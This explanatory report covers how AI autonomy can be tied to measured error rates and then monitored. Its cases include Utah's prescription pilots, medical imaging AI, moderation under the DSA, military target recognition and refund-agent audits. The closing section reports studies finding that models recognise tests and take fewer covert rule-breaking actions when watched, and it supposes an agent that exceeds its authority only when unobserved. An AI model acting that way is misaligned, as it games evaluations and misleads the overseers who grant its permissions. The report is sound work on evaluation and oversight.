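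Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. If tuning only moves the AI's threshold, it will also let more risky requests through. Access to the patient's medical records might reduce needless referrals without increasing that risk.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, reports that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The state now expects this comparison in every pilot's public reports, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. The comparison is useful because it keeps the state from blaming the AI for cases on which physicians would disagree anyway. But two physicians may disagree mostly about borderline cases, while an AI with the same disagreement rate might occasionally miss something obvious.

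How serious the disagreements are therefore matters as well as how many there are. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status update from about three months into the pilot, put the reported cases between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found potential weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

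### Numeric limits in a second pilot

Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no figure that the AI must reach. A second Utah pilot, in which Legion renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, does set such figures. A third company, Nolla Health, issues first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

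| Pilot | Checked before the prescription is issued | Checked afterwards | Later checks | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, about 190 common drugs | 250 patients | 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure |
| Legion, psychiatric renewals | 250 requests | 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health, acne treatments applied to the skin | 100 patients | 500 patients | Weekly sample | None reported |

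Legion's AI has a narrower job than Doctronic's. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it must pass the case to a person if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

To exceed 98% agreement on 250 requests, Legion's AI can have at most four disagreements. With four, the upper bound on its disagreement rate would be about 3.6%. An AI whose true disagreement rate was exactly 2% would pass 44% of the time. The second stage is more informative because it allows nine disagreements in 1,000 requests, which would put the upper bound at about 1.6%.

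Doctronic's early results, 91% on one measure and 97% on the other, would fail Legion's first test, which requires 98%. The comparison is rough because the two companies handle different drugs, but it shows how much depends on whether the state sets a threshold in advance.

Nolla Health has to collect the least evidence, although choosing a first treatment seems harder than renewing an old one. A hundred cases without an error only put an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate. The low stakes may justify this, since the AI doesn't treat severe acne or prescribe pills, and can choose only among treatments that people have already approved. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases.

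### Objections from physicians

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires clinical judgement, and that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without it may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, replying in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every decision. That answers the concern about the first stage but not the later ones, when a physician will no longer approve renewals in advance. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and in May the members present at a meeting voted unanimously to ratify it, according to the minutes of the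 Utah Medical Board (2026).

The American College of Physicians objected that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not by itself show that the AI is safe to use independently. One reason is that the reviewers judge each renewal from the information the AI gathered. The medical board's chair, Alan Smith, pointed out that patients may leave out part of their history. If a patient forgets to mention a new heart condition, the AI and the physician may both approve the renewal, and the case will count as agreement.

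Access to medical records could catch some of these omissions. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make such access a condition of the pilot. The state's slides for the board list improved record requirements and outside validation of Doctronic's data among the changes to the pilot.

### Who sets Utah's limit, and what follows a failure

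The AI office and the state's licensing division decide whether Doctronic moves to the next stage, and the medical board only advises them. They have not published a comparison of the harm from a wrong renewal with the harm from a delayed one. Patients whose renewals are delayed may run out of blood pressure pills and skip doses. In its proposal, Doctronic cites estimates that Americans' failure to take prescribed medicines costs $100 billion to $300 billion a year in direct healthcare expenses. But after three months the office had no robust evidence of the pilot's benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. Without those measurements, it can't tell how many wrong renewals the benefits would justify.

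If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. The office can also end the pilot at any time for any reason. But the agreement has no equivalent of the demotion rule in *The Digital Apprentice*, which would automatically return the AI to an earlier stage at a particular error rate.

In the last stage, the office might not notice a problem for some time. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% are wrong. If physicians review 5% of the renewals, there is about a 60% chance that a month's sample contains no errors.

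The state removed one drug from Doctronic's list while the rest of the pilot continued, which shows that it can withdraw permission for one category at a time. The slides do not include the reason for the removal.

Patients keep their right to sue. The licensing division has agreed not to discipline physicians just for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for its AI, but courts have not yet decided whether a company like it is responsible for mistakes as a physician would be, as law professor Michelle Mello explains in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

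Federal requirements may also apply. Sara Gerke, another law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla Health's system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Since April 2018, the FDA has allowed an AI system called IDx-DR to make a diagnosis without a physician. The system examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to blood vessels in the eye that can cause blindness. It refers adults with more than mild disease to an eye specialist and advises the others to return in 12 months.

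Unlike Doctronic's agreement, the system's pivotal trial had numeric minimums from the start, 85% for the hit rate (sensitivity) and 82.5% for the correct-rejection rate (specificity). The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The system achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, and could analyse the photographs of 96% of participants.

The hit rate exceeded the 85% minimum, but its 95% interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not rule out a true rate below the minimum. A regulator that required the lower bound to exceed 85% would have needed a larger trial or a better system.

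When a system that misses one case in eight acts alone, its errors do less harm than they may first appear to. Suppose it screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. It finds 87 of them, misses 13 and needlessly refers about 84 healthy people. The disease usually develops slowly, so many of the 13 can still get treatment if next year's screening finds it. The needless referrals lead to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have regularly anyway. The trial's minimums are consistent with this reasoning, although they did not come from an explicit calculation of the harm from each kind of error.

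An algorithm can perform much worse in ordinary clinics than in a trial. In 2021, Aaron Lee and colleagues tested seven retinopathy algorithms on retinal photographs from nearly 24,000 American veterans. The algorithms detected between 51% and 86% of cases, a range wide enough that a clinic should test a system on its own patients before relying on it. The researchers did not reveal which company made which algorithm, so the results can't be used to judge any particular product.

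Manufacturers must report serious injuries to the FDA, which can order a recall. But a missed case of retinopathy is hard to discover, because nobody examines the patient's eyes for another year. To measure the miss rate in use, a clinic would need a specialist to examine a random sample of the people the AI cleared.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

IDx-DR gives a result for nearly everyone it screens. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, acts alone only on the chest X-rays it classifies as clearly normal, and radiologists read the rest. ChestLink received European certification as a medical device in 2022.

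In 2023, Louis Plesner and colleagues in Denmark estimated what this system would do with the X-rays of 1,529 hospital patients, treating any abnormality as the signal to detect.

| | System reports it as normal | System leaves it to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-ray (1,100) | 10 | 1,090 |
| Normal X-ray (429) | 120 | 309 |

The system caught 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, including all but one of the 617 with critical findings. It would have handled 130 X-rays, or 8.5% of the total.

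Of the 130 X-rays the system cleared, 10 (1 in 13) were abnormal. The share was this high because 72% of the patients had an abnormality. In a clinic where only 10% of X-rays were abnormal, a system with the same hit and false-alarm rates would clear a larger share of X-rays, about a quarter, and only about 1 in 280 of those would be abnormal.

The original radiology reports had caught only 72% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. The 72% figure may exaggerate how much radiologists overlook, since they often leave out findings that don't affect treatment. The 93.5% figure is harder to dismiss, and suggests that a second reading by a person would not necessarily catch what the system misses.

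The study measured misses but did not assign a weight to the harm they cause. A hospital might find even one critical miss in 130 cleared X-rays unacceptable, and with so few X-rays the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. European law requires the manufacturer to report serious incidents, but if no radiologist looks at an X-ray, the hospital may learn of a miss only when the patient becomes ill.

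### Error rates under the EU's Digital Services Act

Online platforms need no comparable permission to let AI remove posts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to report how accurate their automated moderation is, including its possible error rate. The largest platforms must break these figures down by official EU language. Reports published from early 2026 must follow the European Commission's common format.

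The disclosures resemble task error rates, but the Act allows different definitions of an error. Suppose a platform automatically removes 100,000 posts, of which 10,000 broke no rule. If auditors check a random sample, they will find an error rate of about 10%. If the platform counts only successful appeals, and users successfully appeal 5% of the wrongful removals, it will report 0.5%. Neither figure includes harmful posts that the system left up. Readers therefore need to know the definition before they compare two platforms or conclude that a system is reliable enough to act alone.

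A platform that wanted to set permissions by category would need the error rate for each type of content in each language. A breakdown by language alone can show that a system works well in German but poorly in Maltese, but not that it is good at recognising spam and poor at recognising threats.

The Act does not set a maximum error rate or require a platform to stop automating a category when errors are common. The platform chooses how much risk to accept and does not have to publish a calculation of the resulting harm, although it must consider users' fundamental rights when it enforces its rules.

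A user can complain to the platform about a wrong removal, and the platform must reverse the decision if the complaint is justified. The Act limits AI autonomy for this category of work. A platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions whatever the system's error rate. The Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act, but a high error rate is not in itself a breach.

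## When conditions change after autonomy is granted

An error rate describes only the cases on which someone measured it. Distribution shift is a difference between those cases and the ones a system meets in use. Suppose the company has switched to a better agent, which gets 1% of refunds wrong instead of 5%. That is below the 2.5% limit, so the agent now pays refunds without review. Its error rate could still rise for any of four reasons:

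| What changes | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of cases | A new shop abroad raises foreign-currency refunds from 5% of the total to 30% | Recalculate the error rate for the new mix |
| How cases look | Customers send phone photographs of receipts instead of PDF files | Test the agent on photographs |
| The right answer | The company extends its return period from 30 days to 60, but the agent applies the old rule | Correct the agent's instructions and the test's answer key |
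| The AI | The developer releases a new model | Repeat the whole test |

A change in the mix of cases can push the agent's error rate over the limit even if it handles each kind of case as well as before. If the agent gets 10% of foreign-currency refunds wrong and 0.5% of the others, its overall error rate rises from about 1% to 3.4% when the shop opens. Patriot's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles failed in Iraq for a similar reason.

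Small differences in how a case looks can matter too. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan".

A change is hardest to notice when a new rule alters which answers are correct. Requests look the same, and the agent is as confident as before. Repeating the old test would not reveal the change, because its answer key still follows the old rule.

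### What happened to military target recognition

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental program for recognising targets (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success*). The program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time.

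The 90% in the headline was the program's own confidence while it was failing, so the headline doesn't show that accuracy fell from 90% to 25%. Defense One gives no accuracy figure for the first sensor. Simpson's wording leaves it unclear whether the program's confidence averaged 90% or the program had high confidence in 90% of cases. Either way, a rule that let it act whenever its confidence was high would have given very little protection.

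The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change caused the failure. Simpson blamed the training data.

The other well-known case is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in drone video and satellite images. According to Bloomberg's podcast *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project* (2024), soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, and Maven about 60%. Maven's figure could drop to 30% when an image contained snow or cloud, or when the system was looking for a new type of object. The podcast doesn't give false-alarm rates, or a figure for soldiers looking at snowy images, who might also do worse.

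Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter behind those figures and author of a later book about Maven, told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in desert conditions fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, they couldn't recognise tanks or objects in snow or tell whether a tank had lost its turret, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The scores started to recover after the military collected satellite images of the Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had suppliers retrain the algorithms, sometimes overnight, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

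Manson doesn't give a figure for the recovery. All these accounts also come from one reporter, so they aren't independent evidence. But they describe the same pattern, and the cause is plausible.

Every US combatant command now uses Maven's wider platform, and the military has used it in the 2026 war with Iran. Its algorithms can also recognise a Chinese destroyer, after an effort begun in 2023 to collect images of Chinese ships. But according to The Wire China, a drop of spray on the lens can still disrupt tracking on a boat with only one camera, and accuracy remains lower than anyone would want.

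In Ukraine, Maven was least accurate at the start of the war, before anyone had collected data on the new conditions. A company faces the same problem in the first weeks after it opens a shop abroad. It could have a clerk approve the new shop's refunds until the agent has got 119 in a row right, which is enough to show that its error rate is within the 2.5% limit. Meanwhile, the agent could keep issuing other refunds without approval.

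### How the permission itself changes the work

Granting autonomy can itself change which cases the agent receives. Clerks who see the agent handle refunds well may start giving it disputed ones, which they used to settle themselves. If they add 100 disputed refunds a month to the 900 refunds it already handles, and the agent gets 20% of the disputed ones wrong, its overall error rate rises from 1% to 2.9%.

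Maven's tasks grew in a similar way. It began as a tool for finding objects in drone video. According to Bateman and Manson, the military later adapted algorithms for finding things like tanks in satellite images to run on board drones and recognise Chinese ships. One reason the effort partly failed was that the software was hard to fit to many kinds of drone. An accuracy figure for finding tanks in satellite images would not have shown how well the algorithms could recognise ships from a drone.

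Opponents also adapt. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, 2026) reports that Russian forces have painted vivid stripes on military vehicles to confuse the computer vision that helps Ukrainian drones find them. Todd Humphreys of the lab explains that striped vehicles no longer look like the images in the training data. He expects any one pattern to work only briefly. Developers can retrain the software on thousands of images of striped vehicles, but Russia can then change the paint.

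UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) points out that people still fly these drones remotely. Opponents can therefore adapt before the drones are fully autonomous. The lab gives no error rates for striped vehicles, so it is unclear how well the paint works. For a company, the opponents are people who commit refund fraud. If they discover that the agent pays claims below $40 without human approval, they will probably submit many claims for $39.

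The permission also removes the main source of information about errors. While a clerk reviewed every refund and caught 80% of the wrong ones, an agent with a 1% error rate had a recorded rate of 0.8%. Once review ends, the company learns of an error only if somebody complains, and customers who receive too much money rarely do. If one wrong refund in ten leads to a complaint and the true error rate rises to 5%, the recorded rate will be 0.5%, and the agent will seem to have improved.

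Something similar may be happening in the military. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Maven's platform could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Commanders still make the final decision, but Manson, a reporter, warns that the process is now so fast that people are losing the ability to check what lies behind it. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but the same staff handling five times as many targets would have a fifth as much time for each.

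### Estimating a new base rate without new labels

If only the base rate has changed, a company can sometimes estimate the new one before anyone has checked new cases. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. It flags about 0.1% of patients for months, then 5% in January. The model's known hit and false-alarm rates make it possible to estimate how many of the January patients are ill before any of them have been diagnosed.

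With two possible answers, the method reduces to one formula:

new base rate = (share of cases flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the balanced checker, with its 90% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate, runs in the background on the refunds the agent pays. The signal is a wrong refund, so the base rate is the agent's error rate. When the agent gets 1% wrong, the checker flags 10.8% of refunds. If that rises to 14%, the formula gives an error rate of (14 − 10) ÷ 80, or 5%. With 900 refunds a month, the margin of error on that estimate is almost three percentage points either way, so it is more useful as an early warning than as a measurement.

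Lipton and colleagues make three assumptions:

- Wrong refunds look the way wrong refunds did before, and right ones look the way right ones did. Only their shares have changed.
- The original test included every kind of answer that now occurs.
- The checker does better than chance.

If the increase comes from a new kind of error, the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, if the checker catches only half of the new mix of wrong refunds, it will flag 12% of all refunds, and the formula will estimate an error rate of 2.5% when the true rate is 5%.

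A related method corrects the probability attached to each case. Saerens and colleagues published it in 2002, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes how it works:

1. Start with the old base rate.
2. Adjust each case's probability to fit the current estimate of the base rate.
3. Average the adjusted probabilities to get a new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

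The adjustment in step 2 uses Bayes' rule to multiply the odds of an error in each case by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones. Suppose the agent is 98% sure that a refund is right, and its error rate has risen from 1% to 5%. The odds of an error go up by a factor of 5.2, so the refund is only about 90% likely to be right. That is below the 97.5% threshold for paying without review, so it should now go to the clerk.

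*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* points out that the original method assumes the model's probabilities are reasonably accurate, which later papers rarely mention. The Air Force program, which was 90% confident and 25% accurate, would not have met this assumption. The method also can't restore an answer that an earlier step has ruled out. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) examines systems that first narrow the possible answers to a group and then choose within it. If the group excludes the right answer, that answer has a probability of zero, and multiplying it by any number leaves it at zero. In a simulation, the estimated base rates became steadily less accurate as the first step chose the wrong group more often.

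### Reweighting old test cases

When the mix of inputs changes, a company can reweight its old test cases in the same way as simulated ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, applied this idea to conformal prediction, which produces a range or set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Each old case gets the weight

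*w* = how common such a case is now ÷ how common it was in the test

They tried it on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90%. Without a shift, the ranges contained the right value 90.2% of the time. When the researchers changed the mix of measurements, this fell to 82.2%. With exact weights, it went back up to 90.8%, but the results varied more from trial to trial, because a few heavily weighted cases had a large influence. A common rule of thumb for how many cases the weighted data are worth is

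effective number of cases = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose the company tested its agent on 900 refunds, 45 of them in a foreign currency, and foreign-currency refunds now make up 30% of all refunds. To match the current mix, each of the 45 gets a weight of 6 and each of the other 855 a weight of 0.74. The weighted error rate is then about as precise as one measured on 389 refunds drawn from the current mix.

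Weighting assumes that a refund is as likely to be wrong as a similar-looking one was before. It also requires accurate weights and at least some test cases of every kind that now occurs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the same approach can handle a changed base rate, with weights for each answer instead of each kind of input. But the company has to know which kind of change has occurred. Lipton and colleagues point out that in an epidemic, the same cough is more likely than usual to mean pneumonia, so a correction that assumes the usual likelihood will underestimate the number of sick people.

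Like those of conformal risk control, the guarantees of standard weighted methods hold only on average over possible test sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives limits that hold for most individual test sets. Earlier limits depended on the largest weight. In one of the paper's examples, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the test data and 1% of the cases in use, so its weight is about 21, and the earlier limits treat the test set as if it were 21 times smaller. The new limits depend mainly on the average weight of the most heavily weighted cases, and the share of cases averaged equals the error rate the user accepts. With a 5% error target, the average in this example is taken over the top 5% of cases and is 5.2.

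This improvement helps when the growing subgroup is still rare. The company's foreign-currency refunds now make up 30% of the total, far more than its 2.5% error limit, so the relevant average is the full weight of 6. By this measure, the 900 tested refunds count as only about 150, and testing more foreign-currency refunds would be simpler.

Language models add a further difficulty because nobody can say how common a particular prompt is. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones and use its output to calculate the weights. A very unfamiliar prompt could still get so much weight that the method would have to include every possible answer, which would be correct but useless. They avoid this by replacing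 the new prompt's weight with a fixed value, by default the largest weight among the old prompts. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this met the target more reliably than the standard method, especially when the subjects differed a lot. The company would need only a batch of new requests, without the correct answers. But the weights would not reflect differences in difficulty between requests with similar meanings.

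### When someone updates the model

A company cannot use any of these corrections to predict how a new model will perform. Even a change of settings can invalidate a test. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the models and questions the same but changed the numerical precision, which operators often reduce to save memory, and the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its top answer.

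They tried 12 combinations of these settings on eight small language models. For one combination, on a test of academic knowledge, they compared two ways of choosing the confidence threshold:

| Settings when choosing the threshold | How often the set contained the right answer (target 90%) |
|---|---|
| Same as in use | 90.2% |
| Different from those in use, average | 63.9% |
| Different from those in use, worst case | 50.8% |

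The effect varied widely between models and tests, and a mismatch sometimes made the sets more cautious than necessary, so a company can't apply a standard correction.

Changing the temperature does not change which answer a model ranks first. The agent could get just as many refunds right as before, but its "98% sure" would mean something different, so the threshold for passing refunds to the clerk would be wrong. A company that repeated only its accuracy test would miss this. Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest choosing a threshold for every combination of settings and using the most cautious one. This sends more cases to the clerk, and it protects against changes among the combinations tested but not against a new model.

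Refunds are easy to re-test because the test needs only a few days' worth, and a clerk can approve those. Deletions would take years to re-test, so the company should keep using the old model for them if it can, or have people approve them again.

### Monitoring permitted actions

The most direct way to detect a shift is to carefully check a random sample of the actions the agent has taken. Suppose the company audits 200 of its 900 refunds each month and raises an alarm if at least six are wrong. The table compares this with auditing 20 refunds and raising an alarm if at least two are wrong.

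| True error rate | Chance of an alarm in a month, 200 audited | Chance of an alarm in a month, 20 audited |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| 2.5% (the limit) | 38% | 9% |
| 5% | 94% | 26% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 61% |

Both audits raise about the same number of false alarms, but the small one usually misses a rise in the error rate to 5%. The small audit would take almost four months on average to detect the rise, and during that time the agent would make 36 extra bad refunds each month, at a cost of $3,600.

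If an audit costs $2, like a review, 200 of them cost $400 a month. Together with the $900 in losses from wrong refunds, the total is $1,300, compared with $1,980 if the clerk reviewed every refund. So the company still saves money after paying for the audits. However, if the auditor recognises only 80% of wrong refunds, the chance of catching a rise in the error rate to 5% in the first month falls from 94% to 81%.

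A random sample can also miss problems in a small subgroup. If 5% of refunds are in a foreign currency, a sample of 200 contains only about 10 of them. The company could instead audit all 45 of the month's foreign-currency refunds and 155 of the others, and set a separate alarm for each group.

Factories have long used control charts for this purpose. A control chart plots the error rate of each sample and usually raises an alarm when a sample is more than three standard deviations above the normal rate. For 200 refunds with a normal error rate of 1%, that limit is

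1% + 3 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 200) = 3.1%

which means an alarm at seven errors. False alarms would drop to 0.4% a month, and the chance of catching a rise to 5% would drop to 88%. The chart also shows slow trends. Four months with two, three, four and five errors would never reach the limit, but they would be a good reason to investigate.

If the change comes early in the month, a company that relies on a monthly count learns of it late. A sequential test updates its result after every audited refund. One version, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, resembles the betting test that Kotte used. The company starts with an imaginary $1. Each wrong refund multiplies the sum by 5, because an error is five times as likely at a 5% error rate as at 1%. Each right one multiplies it by 0.96, because a right refund is slightly less likely at the 5% rate. If the sum falls below $1, the company resets it to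 $1, so that a long good record can't hide a sudden change. The company raises an alarm when the sum reaches $1,000.

With this rule, a rise to 5% would set off the alarm after an average of about 200 audited refunds or fewer, roughly as fast as the monthly rule. But false alarms would be an average of more than ten years apart, compared with about five years for the monthly rule. The difference matters more for a company with many categories, because with 20 categories like this one, the monthly rule would give about four false alarms a year.

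### Withdrawing the permission

After an alarm, the company should bring back review before looking for the cause. Needless review at a 1% error rate costs $1,080 a month more than letting the agent act alone, while going without review at a 5% error rate costs $1,800 a month more than reviewing.

For rare and serious actions, even a complete audit is slow to detect a rise in errors. If the agent's error rate on deletions rose from 0.05% to 0.5%, an audit of all 100 deletions in a month would have only a 39% chance of finding any error. Expiry dates, like those in the security autonomy matrix, are more useful because they apply even when an audit detects nothing. They also help when auditors have overlooked a change in the rules. The date should come sooner where conditions change quickly.

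Amazon Web Services' *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* sets out a complete set of rules for withdrawing autonomy. In this design, each agent has one of four permission levels and a score from 0 to 100, calculated over its last 50 actions. An agent moves up a level only if its score stays above the required threshold for all 50 actions. It moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a minimum or if the system detects an attempt to plant instructions in its input. The promotion threshold is five points above the demotion threshold, so that an agent near the boundary doesn't keep switching. Each change to the agent's prompt, configuration or tools triggers a new test, and a single unauthorised action in a simulated attack blocks the release.

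These rules are sensible, but the score behind them is too coarse for permissions by category. The score covers everything the agent does, and accuracy makes up only a quarter of it. The top level starts at 91, so an agent with perfect marks for everything else could get 36% of its tasks wrong and keep full access, as long as it stayed above the safety minimum. Fifty actions are also too few, because an agent that gets 5% of its tasks wrong has an 8% chance of making no errors in 50.

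The design also uses the rate at which people reject the agent's proposals, but that rate loses most of its value once an agent reaches the top level, where people check its work only afterwards. AWS partly makes up for this by planting test cases with known answers in the agent's ordinary work. Re-tests triggered by the company's own changes may not run when an outside supplier changes the model, so the company should also test on a schedule. Rabanser and colleagues likewise recommend repeating tests over time, because reliability can decline unnoticed as databases, data formats and tools change.

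### Models that recognise a test

Test results are a good guide only if the agent behaves the same way in ordinary work, but language models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, distinguished them with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both models and people recognised tests of agents more easily than tests of chatbots.

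Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they believed they were being tested than when they believed they were not. Anti-scheming training reduced the rate of covert actions for OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but some of that improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests.

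Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in 5% of real refunds but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Its measured error rate will be 1%, and it will get its permission. More tests would only narrow the confidence bound around the wrong figure.

Test recognition is probably a smaller problem for honest mistakes, because an agent that misreads blurred receipts will misread them in a test too. It matters most for errors the agent could choose to avoid, such as ignoring a spending limit.

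One remedy is to make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real work. Planted cases must be realistic too, because an agent may notice that a customer doesn't exist. Developers can also try to suppress a model's internal signs that it has recognised a test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that the ordinary results had been too favourable.

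Random audits avoid much of the problem. The company can choose which refunds to audit after the agent has paid them, so the agent can't tell which ones will be audited. But the company can audit unreviewed work only after it has granted the permission. Before that, the agent works on real refunds that a clerk approves, and it might be more careful because it knows about the clerk. The company can reduce this risk by making the payment tool look the same to the agent whether or not a clerk will check the payment. In AWS's design, an agent sees only the tools that its current level might allow, so it could work out from the list how much the company trusts it.
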